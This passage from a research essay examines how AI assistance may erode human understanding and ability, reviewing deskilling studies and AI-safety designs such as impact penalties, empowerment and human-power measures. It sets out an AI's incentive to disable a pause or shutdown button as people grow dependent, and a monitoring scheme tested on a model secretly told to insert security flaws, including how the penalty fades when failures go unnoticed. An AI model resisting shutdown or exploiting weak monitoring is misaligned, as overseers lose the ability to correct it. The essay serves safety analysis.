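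Some participants also passed on a written theory of what made the wheel fast. This affected what people understood but had no noticeable effect on how quickly the wheels improved. Most of the theories were inaccurate because they covered only one of the two factors, and people who inherited one of these explored less widely. These results support the view that ability does not always depend on understanding.

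Unlike the town, which lost knowledge it once had, the participants in the experiment started out ignorant and stayed that way. Their task also stayed the same throughout. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* describes how people successfully prepare manioc, a root crop, by copying a series of steps whose reasons they don't know. The paper warns that such copying can fail when the situation changes, and the card beside the pump has the same weakness.

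Osiurak and colleagues repeated much of the wheel experiment in Lyon and drew a different conclusion. According to *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024), the Lyon group argued that people need technical reasoning to pass on technical principles. Technical reasoning is the ability to reason about how physical objects behave, often without words. The group found that reproducing a predecessor's wheel could improve this ability. They also found that people who worked on the wheel came to understand it better even if they inherited nothing, while people who didn't work on it understood it less well.

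Högberg and colleagues then ran a third version in Gothenburg with 90 people in 18 chains. The wheels again got faster and nearly reached the highest possible speed by the fourth person. Scores on the ten-pair test rose only slightly and did not correlate with wheel speed. But the participants' written theories, which the researchers marked from 0 to 4, improved by about 0.4 points per person over the first four people in a chain. Better theories were also associated with faster wheels.

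They concluded that the original test was flawed, because participants practised building wheels but had to answer questions about comparing them. If they were right, the people in Derex and colleagues' chains may have learned something that the test missed. However, some of the improvement in theory scores may have come from copying good sentences, because each participant read the previous person's theory before writing one. The Gothenburg participants also knew some physics from school, and the researchers think they brought general technical knowledge to the task.

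The three experiments don't settle how much the participants understood, but they show that people can build a nearly perfect wheel and still do poorly when asked to compare two wheels. The Lyon finding about practice may matter more for the town, because if people learn how a thing works by working on it, they lose that practice when an AI takes over the work.

### Taking the AI away

Several studies have tested this by giving people an AI and then removing it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students in Turkey. Some students practised with GPT Base, a chatbot built on GPT-4, and others with GPT Tutor, a version with safeguards meant to protect their learning. A third group practised without AI.

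Students did better while they had the chatbot. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that after losing access, the GPT Base students did 17% worse than students who had never had a chatbot. The researchers suggest that students had used GPT Base as a crutch during practice. The tutor's safeguards largely prevented this.

Students' unassisted performance fell, and their understanding probably fell with it, since it is hard to do mathematics without understanding some of it. But students can solve a familiar type of problem by following a memorized procedure, so an exam score doesn't separate understanding from memorization.

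Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a smaller effect after a session of about 15 minutes. Adults recruited online did three easy fraction problems alone, then 11 more. For those 11, one group had an AI that already had each solution, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the AI, and everyone did three final problems alone. Among the 585 people in the analysis, the AI group solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the control group, which never had the AI.

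The researchers had found a larger gap, 57% against 74%, in an earlier experiment with 305 people in the analysis. But they had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weaker participants with the AI could avoid exclusion by copying answers, which may have made the gap look larger than it was. In the second experiment, they based exclusions on the problems people did before the AI was available.

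Participants could also skip a problem. In the first experiment, the AI group skipped 20% of the final problems and the control group skipped 11%. If the AI group had skipped only 11% and solved the extra problems at the same rate as the ones they attempted, they would have solved about 63% instead of 57%. Skipping may therefore account for more than a third of the gap in problems solved. In the second experiment, the AI group skipped 10% and the control group 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

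These people probably didn't forget how fractions work in a quarter of an hour. Liu and colleagues suggest that the AI got them used to immediate answers, which made them less willing to work through difficulties. Unassisted ability can therefore fall while understanding stays much the same. A measure based on what people would actually do would count this loss, because someone who gives up doesn't achieve the goal, but we could learn little from the result about what they know.

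In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in ordinary practice at four centres in Poland. The doctors used a camera to look for adenomas, which are growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The centres began using AI to help detect them in late 2021. The researchers examined more than 1,400 colonoscopies performed without AI, comparing those from the three months before it was introduced with those from the three months after.

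According to HMP Global Learning Network, a medical education site, the adenoma detection rate in these examinations, meaning the share in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be small or very large. According to a media release on Scimex, the researchers stress the limits of an observational study. They compared earlier months with later ones, so something else that changed over the winter could explain part of the fall.

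Here too, unassisted performance fell. Nobody tested what the doctors understood about adenomas, and they may have known as much as before but looked less carefully. Detection with AI was probably higher than before, since the release says numerous trials have found that AI increases detection.

A clinic that uses AI for only some examinations needs doctors who can find adenomas both with and without it. Suppose they find adenomas in 35% of patients when they use AI, and their rate without it has fallen from 28.4% to 22.4%. The clinic's overall rate then exceeds the original 28.4% only if doctors use AI in more than about 48% of examinations. If they use it in 30%, the overall rate is about 26%.

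Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Barcaui that found lasting declines in undergraduates' performance after coursework with AI. According to FutureEd, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a June 2026 working paper, adds to the evidence that students use AI to skip the mental work that leads to learning. The paper had not been peer reviewed when FutureEd described it.

### Testing what people understood

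Two experiments on programming tested comprehension more directly. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers to learn Trio, a collection of ready-made code for writing programs that do several things at once. All knew the programming language Python, but none had used Trio. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks, and half could use an AI assistant capable of writing the full solution.

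Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the ideas behind Trio, what a piece of code does and how to find errors in it. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of about 15 percentage points. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, reports a slightly larger gap, with averages of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the others. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, but all of its members finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second.

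Tested comprehension fell, but assisted performance did not. The gap in comprehension was largest on questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to practice, since people working without AI made more mistakes and had to fix them. This matters for control because people who can't tell that something is wrong have no reason to change course.

In an earlier trial of the experiment, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. About a quarter still did so after Shen and Tamkin gave stricter instructions. They then moved to another recruitment platform, where they could check recordings of participants' screens. Anyone who tried to set an AI's penalty by measuring people's unassisted ability would face the same problem, because people who secretly use AI during the test will look more capable than they are.

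In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026) report a similar experiment, with 55 undergraduates in the analysis. The students completed three introductory C programming tasks using either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search. Those with ChatGPT scored 89% on the tasks, and the others scored 69%.

The students then answered ten questions from memory about general programming ideas and details of the code they had just submitted. The ChatGPT group scored 41% and the web-search group scored 53%. After 48 hours, the scores were 39% and 52%. Since both groups forgot very little, the ChatGPT group probably never learned the missing material. On average, students in the ChatGPT group said 45% of the submitted code was their own, compared with 81% in the web-search group.

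Recall is narrower than understanding. A student might forget how a function handled an unusual input but be able to work it out again in a minute. The two groups may also have had different things to remember, since a student who pastes in code from ChatGPT may never have read all of it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that students knew less about their own work, but weaker evidence that they had become worse programmers.

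Neither experiment asked people to write new code without help afterwards. Shen and Tamkin left such questions out of their quiz because small syntax errors would have affected the scores. People who score worse on finding errors would probably also be slower to build something with Trio on their own, but this is an inference.

People's own impressions are an unreliable substitute for such tests. In Bastani and colleagues' study, students who used AI were too optimistic about their learning, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment seem to have judged their learning more accurately, since those who worked without AI reported learning more than those who used it.

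### When help does less harm

How people use an AI seems to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers at work and sorted those with AI into six groups. Three groups of four people each relied on the AI to write or repair their code, and their group averages on the quiz ranged from 24% to 39%. The other three groups, 12 people in total, asked about concepts, asked for explanations along with the code, or asked follow-up questions after getting the code. Their averages ranged from 65% to 86%.

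The average score of those 12 people, weighted by group size, was about 69%. The programmers without AI scored roughly the same, so people who used the AI to understand the task may have lost nothing. The four who handed the whole task to the AI finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes, and scored 39%. The seven who asked only conceptual questions took 22 minutes and scored 65%. If this difference held in larger groups, people could keep most of what they would have learned without AI by working a few minutes longer.

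Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern. In their second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and these people solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the control group's 77%.

However, these people chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for hints may have been more determined to begin with. In Liu and colleagues' study, the people in the AI group who said they hadn't used it at all solved 89% of the final problems. They did much better than the control group, who also worked without AI, so ignoring the AI can't fully explain their success. They were probably more able or more motivated than average, even though the three easy problems at the start had shown no significant difference between the groups.

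Bastani and colleagues' comparison is more convincing because the students didn't choose between GPT Base and GPT Tutor. It suggests that designers can prevent much of the loss by changing how the AI helps. However, the researchers found that the safeguards largely removed the harm, not that students who used the tutor ended up doing better on their own than students who had never used AI.

Other studies have found no loss. Bergh and colleagues describe an early experiment on beginners learning Python, in which AI improved their coding but had no significant effect on what they retained, either immediately or a week later. They also cite a meta-analysis, which combined the results of many studies and found that students with AI worked faster and scored higher on their tasks, but had no significant advantage in learning or ease of understanding.

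People can also lose an AI's help without ending up worse off than before they had it. Shen and Tamkin cite a study by Wiles and colleagues in which consultants without a technical background did data-science tasks with AI. The researchers compared the AI to an exoskeleton because the consultants' new abilities did not last once they lost access to it. The consultants had not learned the skill themselves, and they had no earlier data-science skill to lose.

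Some evidence also points to lasting improvement. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's findings a reassuring signal about computer-aided detection. A system that points out growths on a screen might train doctors to spot them or lead them to stop looking. Budzyń and colleagues' result suggests that doctors in the Polish centres stopped looking, but that may not happen everywhere doctors use such a system.

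### A company that doubled its output

Experiments that last an hour can't show what happens when a whole workplace depends on AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. Pull requests are proposed changes to the company's code that colleagues normally review before merging.

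Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The developers had chosen when to start using AI and how heavily, so the researchers are more confident that AI raised output than they are about the size of the effect. Their main estimate, which removes changes that affected the whole company in a given month, is that AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5.

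The company had more trouble checking this work than producing it. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a review that included a person's written comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

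The number of pull requests also roughly tripled, so unreviewed changes increased more than those percentages alone show. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, about 11 had no human review. The company later had about 310 for every earlier 100, and about 99 of these had no human review, a ninefold increase. People also examined more changes than before, but that number grew much more slowly, and the number with a written human comment rose only from about 39 to 65.

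Visible code quality didn't suffer. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues caution that such figures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The figures also leave out any fault that nobody has noticed.

The study didn't measure understanding. Code review helps developers catch faults and learn about each other's work, so less human review gives them fewer chances to learn. But the developers might have made up for this, for instance by asking an AI to explain the code when they needed to change it. AI-written pull requests also received about 9% more human comments than comparable ones written by people, which suggests that reviewers hadn't stopped paying attention to them.

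The company's code grew from about 4 million to 6.5 million lines between 2024 and 2026. Even if each developer understood as many lines at the end as at the start, the developers could have understood a smaller share of the code. A quiz on a fixed set of facts, like the one about Trio, would not detect this loss, because it can happen without anyone forgetting anything.

### Whether ability falls when understanding does

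The studies of AI use measured different things, which limits what they can show about the link between understanding and ability.

| Study | Performance with AI | Performance without AI | Tested comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | Rose | Fell by 17% | Not tested separately |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Rose | Fell from 77% to 71% | Not tested separately |
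| Budzyń and colleagues | Not part of the comparison | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | Not tested |
| Shen and Tamkin | No significant change in speed | Not tested on new tasks | Fell by about 15 points |
| Bergh and colleagues | Rose from 69% to 89% | Not tested on new tasks | Recall fell from 53% to 41% |
| He and colleagues | Output roughly doubled | Not tested | Not tested |

In this table, a rise or fall means a difference from people who didn't use AI, or from the period before AI arrived.

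Comprehension fell in both experiments that tested it, but performance with the AI did not. Two experiments are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they are consistent with the argument that an AI can supply what people no longer know. A penalty for reducing what people can do with the AI's help would not have applied in either experiment, and probably wouldn't have applied in the other four studies.

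Performance without the AI fell in all three studies that measured it, so a penalty on lost unassisted ability would have applied in each. But none of these studies tested understanding separately, so they can't show how often a loss of understanding reduces what people can do alone. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that part of the fall can come from people giving up. To settle the question, an experiment would need to test the same people, after months of AI use, on what they understand, what they can do with the AI, and what they can do on new problems without it.

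Shen and Tamkin's questions about finding errors come closest to testing whether ability depends on understanding, because they measure both understanding and a skill programmers need. The AI group did worse on these questions without help, even though they had completed their tasks at least as well as the others. This is modest evidence that when people understand less, they also lose some unassisted ability, and that the loss doesn't show in their results with the AI.

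These are also individual skills, which people lost or failed to gain over 15 minutes to a few months. A society's understanding of its institutions may change differently. A programmer who did badly on the quiz could read Trio's documentation, and a doctor who had started to miss adenomas could train with a colleague who hadn't. In the town, the engineers have gone, so the residents would have to learn about the north main from the AI that runs it, and none of these studies tested people who had nobody else to learn from.

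## What AI systems do when human ability is their target or limit

Whether the town's AI would teach the residents about the north main depends on whether its designers penalize it for any change in what people can achieve, penalize it only for reductions, or reward it for increases. Researchers have analyzed in theory how some of these designs would behave, and have built a few small systems that approximate them.

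### When help counts as impact

In a 2018 exchange with Turner, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected to penalizing any change, arguing that an AI under such a penalty would never help people do anything. If AUP's penalty, which counts gains as well as losses, measured a resident's ability instead of the AI's, the penalty for raising the resident's chance of getting a bus stop from 0.3 to 0.9 would be the same as for lowering it from 0.9 to 0.3. Shah expected AUP as written to be bad for people in the same way, to the extent that the AI's ability is a proxy for theirs.

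Turner answered that people's approval makes the two cases different. People are more likely to switch off an AI that does something they dislike, and switching it off changes what it can achieve, so AUP should penalize unwelcome actions more. This only partly reassured Shah, who thought the AI still couldn't build space probes that people wanted but couldn't build alone. He added that if AUP depended mainly on approval, it would be a way of learning people's values, whereas impact measures were meant to work without learning them. Approval is also a weak safeguard for the residents, because they can disapprove only of what they notice.

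Penalizing only reductions or rewarding increases avoids Shah's objection. But none of the three designs distinguishes teaching from taking over. Suppose the dye plant's AI could raise the operator's success rate from 0.90 to 0.95 either by explaining the new panel or by handling the requests itself. If the designers measure assisted ability, then whichever method it uses, the AI loses 0.05 under a penalty on any change, loses nothing under a penalty on reductions, and gains 0.05 under a reward for increases. Only the penalty on any change would discourage the takeover, and it would discourage teaching just as much.

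### Overseers in place of abilities

Turner and his co-authors tested AUP on small grid puzzles and later in SafeLife, a larger simulated world. In both, the penalty was based on what the AI itself could achieve, so the results don't show what would happen if an AI were penalized for reducing what humans can achieve.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* extends the idea to language models by dropping attainable utility. It uses scores from overseers, which can be smaller AI models or anything else that produces a number. The system compares each possible action with a cautious default and adds up how far each overseer's score moves. It multiplies that total by λ to get the penalty, and then adjusts λ after every step:

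new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss is 1 if the action turned out to be harmful and 0 otherwise, α is the failure rate the designers will tolerate, and η sets the speed of adjustment. If the default action is always harmless and the overseers can distinguish it from every other action, the long-run failure rate provably settles at or below α.

In the main test, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic, wrote three patches for each of 300 real software problems, using a small, medium or large budget of steps. Half the time, the large-budget attempt came with a secret instruction to add a security flaw. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, each saw four random files from the project and scored each patch. Always choosing the large-budget patch let a flaw through in 55% of cases and solved 29% of the problems. With α at 5%, the system let a flaw through in 5.0% of cases and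 solved 14.3% of the problems. Always choosing the small-budget patch solved 12%. Weak overseers can therefore restrain a stronger agent, though here doing so roughly halved the number of problems solved.

Nothing in this test measured human ability. A second test used text adventure games, and one of its five overseers specialized in autonomy, but a language model generated that overseer's score using its own judgment. Designers could add an overseer that scored how well people understood the system. The penalty would then be as large for a rise in that score as for a fall, and Shah's objection would apply again.

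The adjustment of λ also depends on people recognizing failures. The researchers knew which patches had flaws because they had planted them. With η at 0.3, as in the test, and α at 5%, each recognized failure raises λ by 0.285 and each step without one lowers it by 0.015, so 19 steps without a recognized failure offset one with a failure. If people noticed only half of the failures, the system would hold the noticed ones to 5%, and the true rate could be about 10%. If they noticed none, λ would fall to zero, removing the penalty. According to the paper, reports of harm in real use may be sparse or come from a fallible judge. If the town's residents stopped recognizing faults, a system like this would restrain the AI less while the recorded failure rate looked fine.

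### Power in bits

Heitzig and Potham measure human ability and mainly propose rewarding increases in it. They also mention using it as a limit, under which the AI may act only if people's expected long-term power is no lower than if that power stayed at today's level, but they warn that such limits may be impossible to satisfy.

They combine a person's capabilities C, the discounted chances of attaining each goal, into a single figure for power:

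I = log₂ (the sum of C² over all goals in the set)

Squaring each capability C gives more weight to reliable options. Two options that always work give log₂ 2, or 1 bit, while four options that each work half the time give log₂ (4 × 0.25), or 0 bits, even though the capabilities add up to 2 in both cases.

Without the discount, the dye plant's operator starts with log₂ (4 × 0.9²), or about 1.7 bits. After the redesign, they have about 1.85 bits with the AI's help and −2 bits if they have to guess. The AI calculates assisted ability, so it counts the redesign as a gain.

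Squaring the probabilities also favours trading a weak skill for certainty elsewhere. Suppose a resident has an even chance of getting a bus stop and an even chance of restarting the pumps by hand. If the AI makes the bus stop certain and the pumps impossible, the sum of squares rises from 0.5 to 1 and the resident's measured power rises by one bit. Heitzig and Potham intended this, and one of their axioms is that moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. That is reasonable for options that matter equally, but people are often already bad at the skills they need in an emergency.

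### What an AI seeking human power would do

Heitzig and Potham derived most of these formulas from axioms about power, and chose the simplest form where the axioms allowed more than one. They then worked out how an AI that tends to increase long-term human power would behave in four invented situations, each with a single person.

In one, the AI decides how many options to offer someone who doesn't always pick the one they want. With k options, the chance that they pick it is

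e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

where β measures how well the person chooses. With capability squared, the AI does best by offering about e^β − 1 options. That is about 19 for someone with a β of 3, who then has about 2.4 bits of power. For someone with a β of 1, it is about two options, which give 0.1 bits. The AI therefore has a reason to keep people good at choosing, and Heitzig and Potham point out that if β varies with the situation, the AI will favour situations where it is higher. This is good support for the view that preserving ability also preserves understanding. But it applies only to choices that people still make. If the residents only have to name what they want, the AI needs to keep them good at naming it, not at running the pumps.

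The AI also checks that people mean what they say. Suppose someone who wants one of two things orders the wrong one by accident 10% of the time, and the discount factor is 0.99 per step. If they don't confirm an order, they choose again. By Heitzig and Potham's formula, the person's capability is 0.891 if the AI obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation and 0.958 if it asks for two, so it asks once. Confirmation helps because mistakes in the model are independent slips. But a resident who doesn't know that the new bus stop will take money from the clinic will confirm the request as readily as they made it.

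Heitzig and Potham also prove that the AI does at least as well if it commits in advance to what it would have done anyway. The proof assumes a perfectly rational person who is unsure how the AI will behave. Once the AI has committed, this person can plan around it and achieve more. Being able to predict the AI is part of understanding it, so this result also favours the optimists. However, people usually can't take in every detail of a complicated plan. Heitzig and Potham therefore consider an AI that labels a few buttons with different plans, chosen so that together they best serve the person's possible goals. A resident could press the right button without knowing how its plan works.

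The remaining situation concerns whether the AI lets people pause it. Let y be a person's power in bits with the AI's help and x their power without it. A working pause button adds 1 bit, because the person can choose whether the AI runs, but pausing it costs them y − x bits. When x and y are large and the AI gives the future nearly full weight, it prefers to leave the button working rather than disable it if

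p × (y − x) < 1

where p is the chance that the person presses the button when they can. With y at 100 and x at 90, the AI keeps the button if p is below about one in ten. If people forget how to manage alone and x falls to 50, p has to be below one in fifty. The less people can do without this AI, the more reason it has to stop them pausing it. An AI that acted on this reason would violate Carey and Everitt's condition of obedience just when people had lost the means to do without it.

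The AI usually disables a button that would destroy it, because the loss of power would be permanent. With the same values of 100 and 90 bits and a discount factor of 0.99, it would keep that button only if the chance of someone pressing it at any given step was below about one in a thousand.

Heitzig and Potham's remedy for dependence is an optional assumption that the AI might break down or turn hostile, which none of the four situations includes. To model a hostile AI, they would reverse the sign of people's power from the moment it turned. Before that moment, the AI would have to prepare people for a successor trying to disempower them. That could be a strong reason to preserve people's skills, but it would depend on the probability of its own corruption that the designers gave the AI.

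Heitzig and Potham also make predictions that they have not formally analyzed. They expect the AI to follow social norms, share resources fairly, and improve its communication with people so that it can ask them for confirmation. They also suspect it would teach people useful skills. But they suggest that an AI doing research might report findings that only it could understand, and so gain more power than the people it was trying to help. They leave testing these predictions to later work.

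### Experiments with empowerment

The systems that researchers have built use a related quantity, empowerment. Its standard form is the largest amount of information that a person's actions could carry about what happens next. A panel with four settings that make four different dyes gives its operator 2 bits of empowerment. Empowerment is still 2 bits if the operator doesn't know which setting makes which dye, because it depends only on whether different actions have different results. Heitzig and Potham's measure would be −2 bits for an operator who has to guess.

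In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) proposed helping people by increasing their empowerment instead of guessing their goals. They showed that this could avoid failures when an AI has the wrong goal or can't tell which of several goals a person has. Empowerment was too slow to compute in real time, so they used a quicker substitute in a study where people operated a simulated machine by remote control. The abstract reports that this helped people with the task but mentions no test of what they understood.

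Myers and colleagues introduced a later version in 2024, based on how the person actually behaves rather than the most informative way they could behave, and found a way for an AI to learn it from data. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier work of this kind had mostly used simple worlds resembling grids or video games.

Ellis and colleagues applied the idea to programming. Coding assistants often suggest a long block of code, and a programmer who accepts it then has to fix the part the assistant got wrong. They trained an assistant to stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. It learns to write the longest stretch of code whose probability, as estimated by a language model, stays above a threshold. They reason that people have little influence over the outcome when they type predictable code, so the assistant should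 type it for them.

In simulated tests, a language model played the programmer on 554 problems. One assistant trained this way more than doubled the share of problems solved, compared with the best alternative. Eighteen people then worked on a programming problem for 25 minutes alone and 15 minutes with each of two assistants. The new assistant was preferred by 78% of them over an ordinary one that made suggestions of limited length. The new assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the ordinary one, and its suggestions were about half as long. People accepted 8.1% of the new assistant's suggestions and 6.2% of the ordinary one's, and they deleted less of what they had accepted from the new one.

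These results concern what people preferred, accepted and deleted, not whether they understood the code. One measure from the simulated tests gives a correct program a lower score the more of the assistant's text the programmer has to read and the more they have to write. With Ellis and colleagues' settings, a correct program scores 0.82 if the programmer reads 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) and writes 200, and 0.86 if they read only 500. This is a reasonable measure of convenience, but programmers also get to know code by reading it.

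An assistant that leaves the decisions to the programmer might still protect understanding better than one that writes everything. However, the number of decisions it leaves depends on how well the language model predicts. Ellis and colleagues gave the model only the program so far, not the problem it was meant to solve. A better model that was also given the problem would predict more of the program, so the assistant would leave fewer decisions to the programmer. If the model could predict everything the programmer was going to write, the assistant would write all of it.

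Predictable work can also be worth doing. When the town still had engineers, an engineer who closed the north main's valve every night would have been entirely predictable, but might also have been the first to notice the valve starting to stick.

### Helping one person at another's expense

In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested what happens to someone the AI isn't trying to help. They simulated a user and a bystander in small grids with walls and movable boxes. Each had a goal to reach, and both could succeed. One assistant tried to increase the user's empowerment, and another inferred the user's goal and helped with it. In a revised version of the paper, they generated 400 layouts and compared each assistant with one that acted at random.

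The empowerment assistant left the bystander with less empowerment in about 39% of all layouts, and the assistant that inferred goals did so in about 66%. Depending on what the assistant was able to do, the rate ranged from 27% to 56% for the empowerment assistant and from 49% to 96% for the one that inferred goals. Increasing a person's options therefore harmed others less often than pursuing the person's goal, but it still often did harm. In some layouts, the assistant stopped on the bystander's goal. In others, it left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there.

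Yang and colleagues then rewarded the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. Of 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user achieved significantly less.

Heitzig and Potham's way of combining people's power protects people more than a sum would, because it gives extra weight to whoever has least. With their parameter for inequality set to 2, if four people each have 1 bit of power and one of them falls to none, no gain to the other three can make up for the loss. This might protect a resident whom the town's AI neglected while it served the others, but it wouldn't protect what the residents know if the AI served them all equally well.

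The user and bystander in these grids were route-planning programs, so the experiment could show a loss of ability but not a loss of human understanding.

### The person inside the calculation

Every measure of human ability needs a model of what people would do, and the models in these experiments are crude. According to Yang and colleagues, the substitute measure that Du and colleagues used simulates a person acting at random many times and measures how much the person's final situation varies. Yang and colleagues' own measure also assumes random actions, which they defend as a cautious assumption for an AI that doesn't know how someone behaves.

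This assumption is a problem because understanding makes no difference to someone who acts at random. In the dye plant, such an operator would get the right dye 25% of the time both before and after the redesign. A measure based on that operator would give the AI no reason to avoid the redesign or to teach anyone how the plant works.

An assistant's wrong model of a person can also accidentally reduce harm to that person. In some layouts, Yang and colleagues let the assistant freeze the bystander in place for three steps. The assistant that inferred goals disempowered the bystander in 96% of these layouts, compared with 27% for the empowerment assistant. Yang and colleagues suggest that the first assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference, while the second gained little from stopping the bystander because it expected them to move at random, although they were actually heading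 for a goal.

Heitzig and Potham describe a more realistic person, who acts partly from habit and partly by imperfect deliberate choice, and has beliefs about what others will do. Designers have to get more things right in such a model. If the AI thinks someone's β is 3 when it is really 1, it will offer 19 options, and the person will pick the one they want only about 13% of the time. Their power will be about −1.6 bits, instead of the 0.1 they would have had with two options. Partly because of such errors, Heitzig and Potham don't want the AI always to take the action with the highest calculated power, since that action may only seem empowering.

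They also consider separately penalising the AI for any gap between what people believe about each other's behaviour and what its model predicts. This would discourage the AI from misleading people and encourage it to share its model with them. It would protect one kind of understanding directly, instead of relying on a drop in people's ability to reveal that they understand less. But if the model was wrong, the AI would be rewarded for teaching people the model's mistakes.

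Underestimating people may be harder to correct than overestimating them. If the AI estimates someone's β at 1 when it is 3, it will offer two options, leaving the person with about 0.9 bits of power instead of 2.4. They will choose well between the two, but the AI will never observe how they would have managed with 19. Heitzig and Potham warn that an AI that acts on its predictions can change what it is predicting. Here, people who rarely get to choose may lose the skill, which would make the AI's low estimate accurate.

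## Whether a slow and shared loss can be charged to any one action

People who rarely use a skill lose it gradually. The town's AI might lower the residents' unassisted ability (what they could do with the AI switched off) by too little to notice in any one week. A penalty applies to particular actions, so even if the designers measured that ability perfectly, they would have to decide what to compare each action with.

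### Three baselines

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tested three baselines for measuring an AI's side effects. The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the AI began work. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the AI had never acted. The stepwise inaction baseline, which AUP uses, is the world as it would be if the AI had taken all its earlier actions but done nothing at this step.

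Comparing today's residents with those of twenty years ago, in the starting state, reveals the town's whole loss. But a penalty based on this comparison also counts changes that the AI didn't cause. If an engineer wants to move away to be near her grandchildren, the AI has a reason to stop her. In one of the tests, a simulated robot crossed a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt was carrying a dish to a hungry customer. When the penalty compared attainable utility with the starting state, the robot took the dish off the belt so that the customer couldn't eat it, although this didn't help the robot reach its goal any sooner.

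With the inaction baseline, the AI has no reason to stop the engineer, who would have left anyway. It is still penalized for the lost knowledge if the council would otherwise have hired a replacement. A known drawback is that a robot may undo its own good work to get back to the baseline. In another test, under some versions of the penalty, a robot collected its reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt and then put the vase back on the belt, where it broke. The same incentive could be useful for lost understanding, though. The AI would be penalized until the residents were as capable as they would have been without it, so it would have a reason to train new engineers. But somebody has to estimate what the town would be like after twenty years without the AI.

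Stepwise inaction requires a guess about a much shorter period, and Krakovna and colleagues found that it avoided both the sushi problem and the vase problem. But this baseline shifts as the loss accumulates, so after ten years the AI compares its next action with doing nothing in a town where people have already forgotten a great deal.

Doing nothing can also be a disastrous default. An AI driving on a winding road would crash if it did nothing. Spilling coffee in the car is better than crashing, so the AI isn't penalized for the spill. Similarly, if the north main would burst on any night when the town's AI did nothing, the AI could rebuild the pumps in a form nobody understands, and the result would still compare well with a flood. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better default, such as following the road, but say it is hard to define one that doesn't depend on the task.

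AUP simulates further steps of inaction to account for delayed effects, which helps only partly. Krakovna and colleagues extend this by comparing the futures with and without the action at every later step instead of just one, but they give later steps less weight. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, a loss that appears only after a year counts for about 2.6% of its size.

### Fifty small steps

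Suppose the designers penalize an action only if it reduces the residents' unassisted ability by more than 1.5% compared with doing nothing at that step. After 50 actions that each reduce it by 1.5%, the residents have 0.985⁵⁰, or about 47%, of the ability they started with, and the AI has received no penalty. If the designers had measured the loss from the starting state instead, the second action would have pushed it past 1.5%.

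The allowance causes the problem here, and AUP as written doesn't have one. If AUP measured the residents' ability on a single goal, the AI would receive a penalty of 0.015λ for each of the 50 steps, for a total of 0.75λ. The penalty for losing the same 53% in one action would be only 0.53λ, because AUP divides each loss by the ability the residents have left at the time. A slow loss can therefore bring a larger penalty than a sudden one, but the AI will still accept it if each step earns enough reward.

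Designers have good reason to want an allowance, however, because small changes are hard to tell from chance. If residents can do a task alone 90% of the time, a 1.5% cut in that rate lowers it to about 88.7%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that change by the usual statistical standard, the designers would need roughly 8,200 trials before the action and as many after it. After 50 such cuts, the success rate is about 42%, and fewer than 20 trials before the first cut and as many after the last would be enough to detect the loss.

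This is a reason to test people over long periods. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that subtle decreases in human control might go unnoticed until people have given up their authority, and suggests methods similar to longitudinal studies, which follow the same subjects for years. Such a study could show that the residents had lost half their ability, but not which of the AI's actions to penalize.

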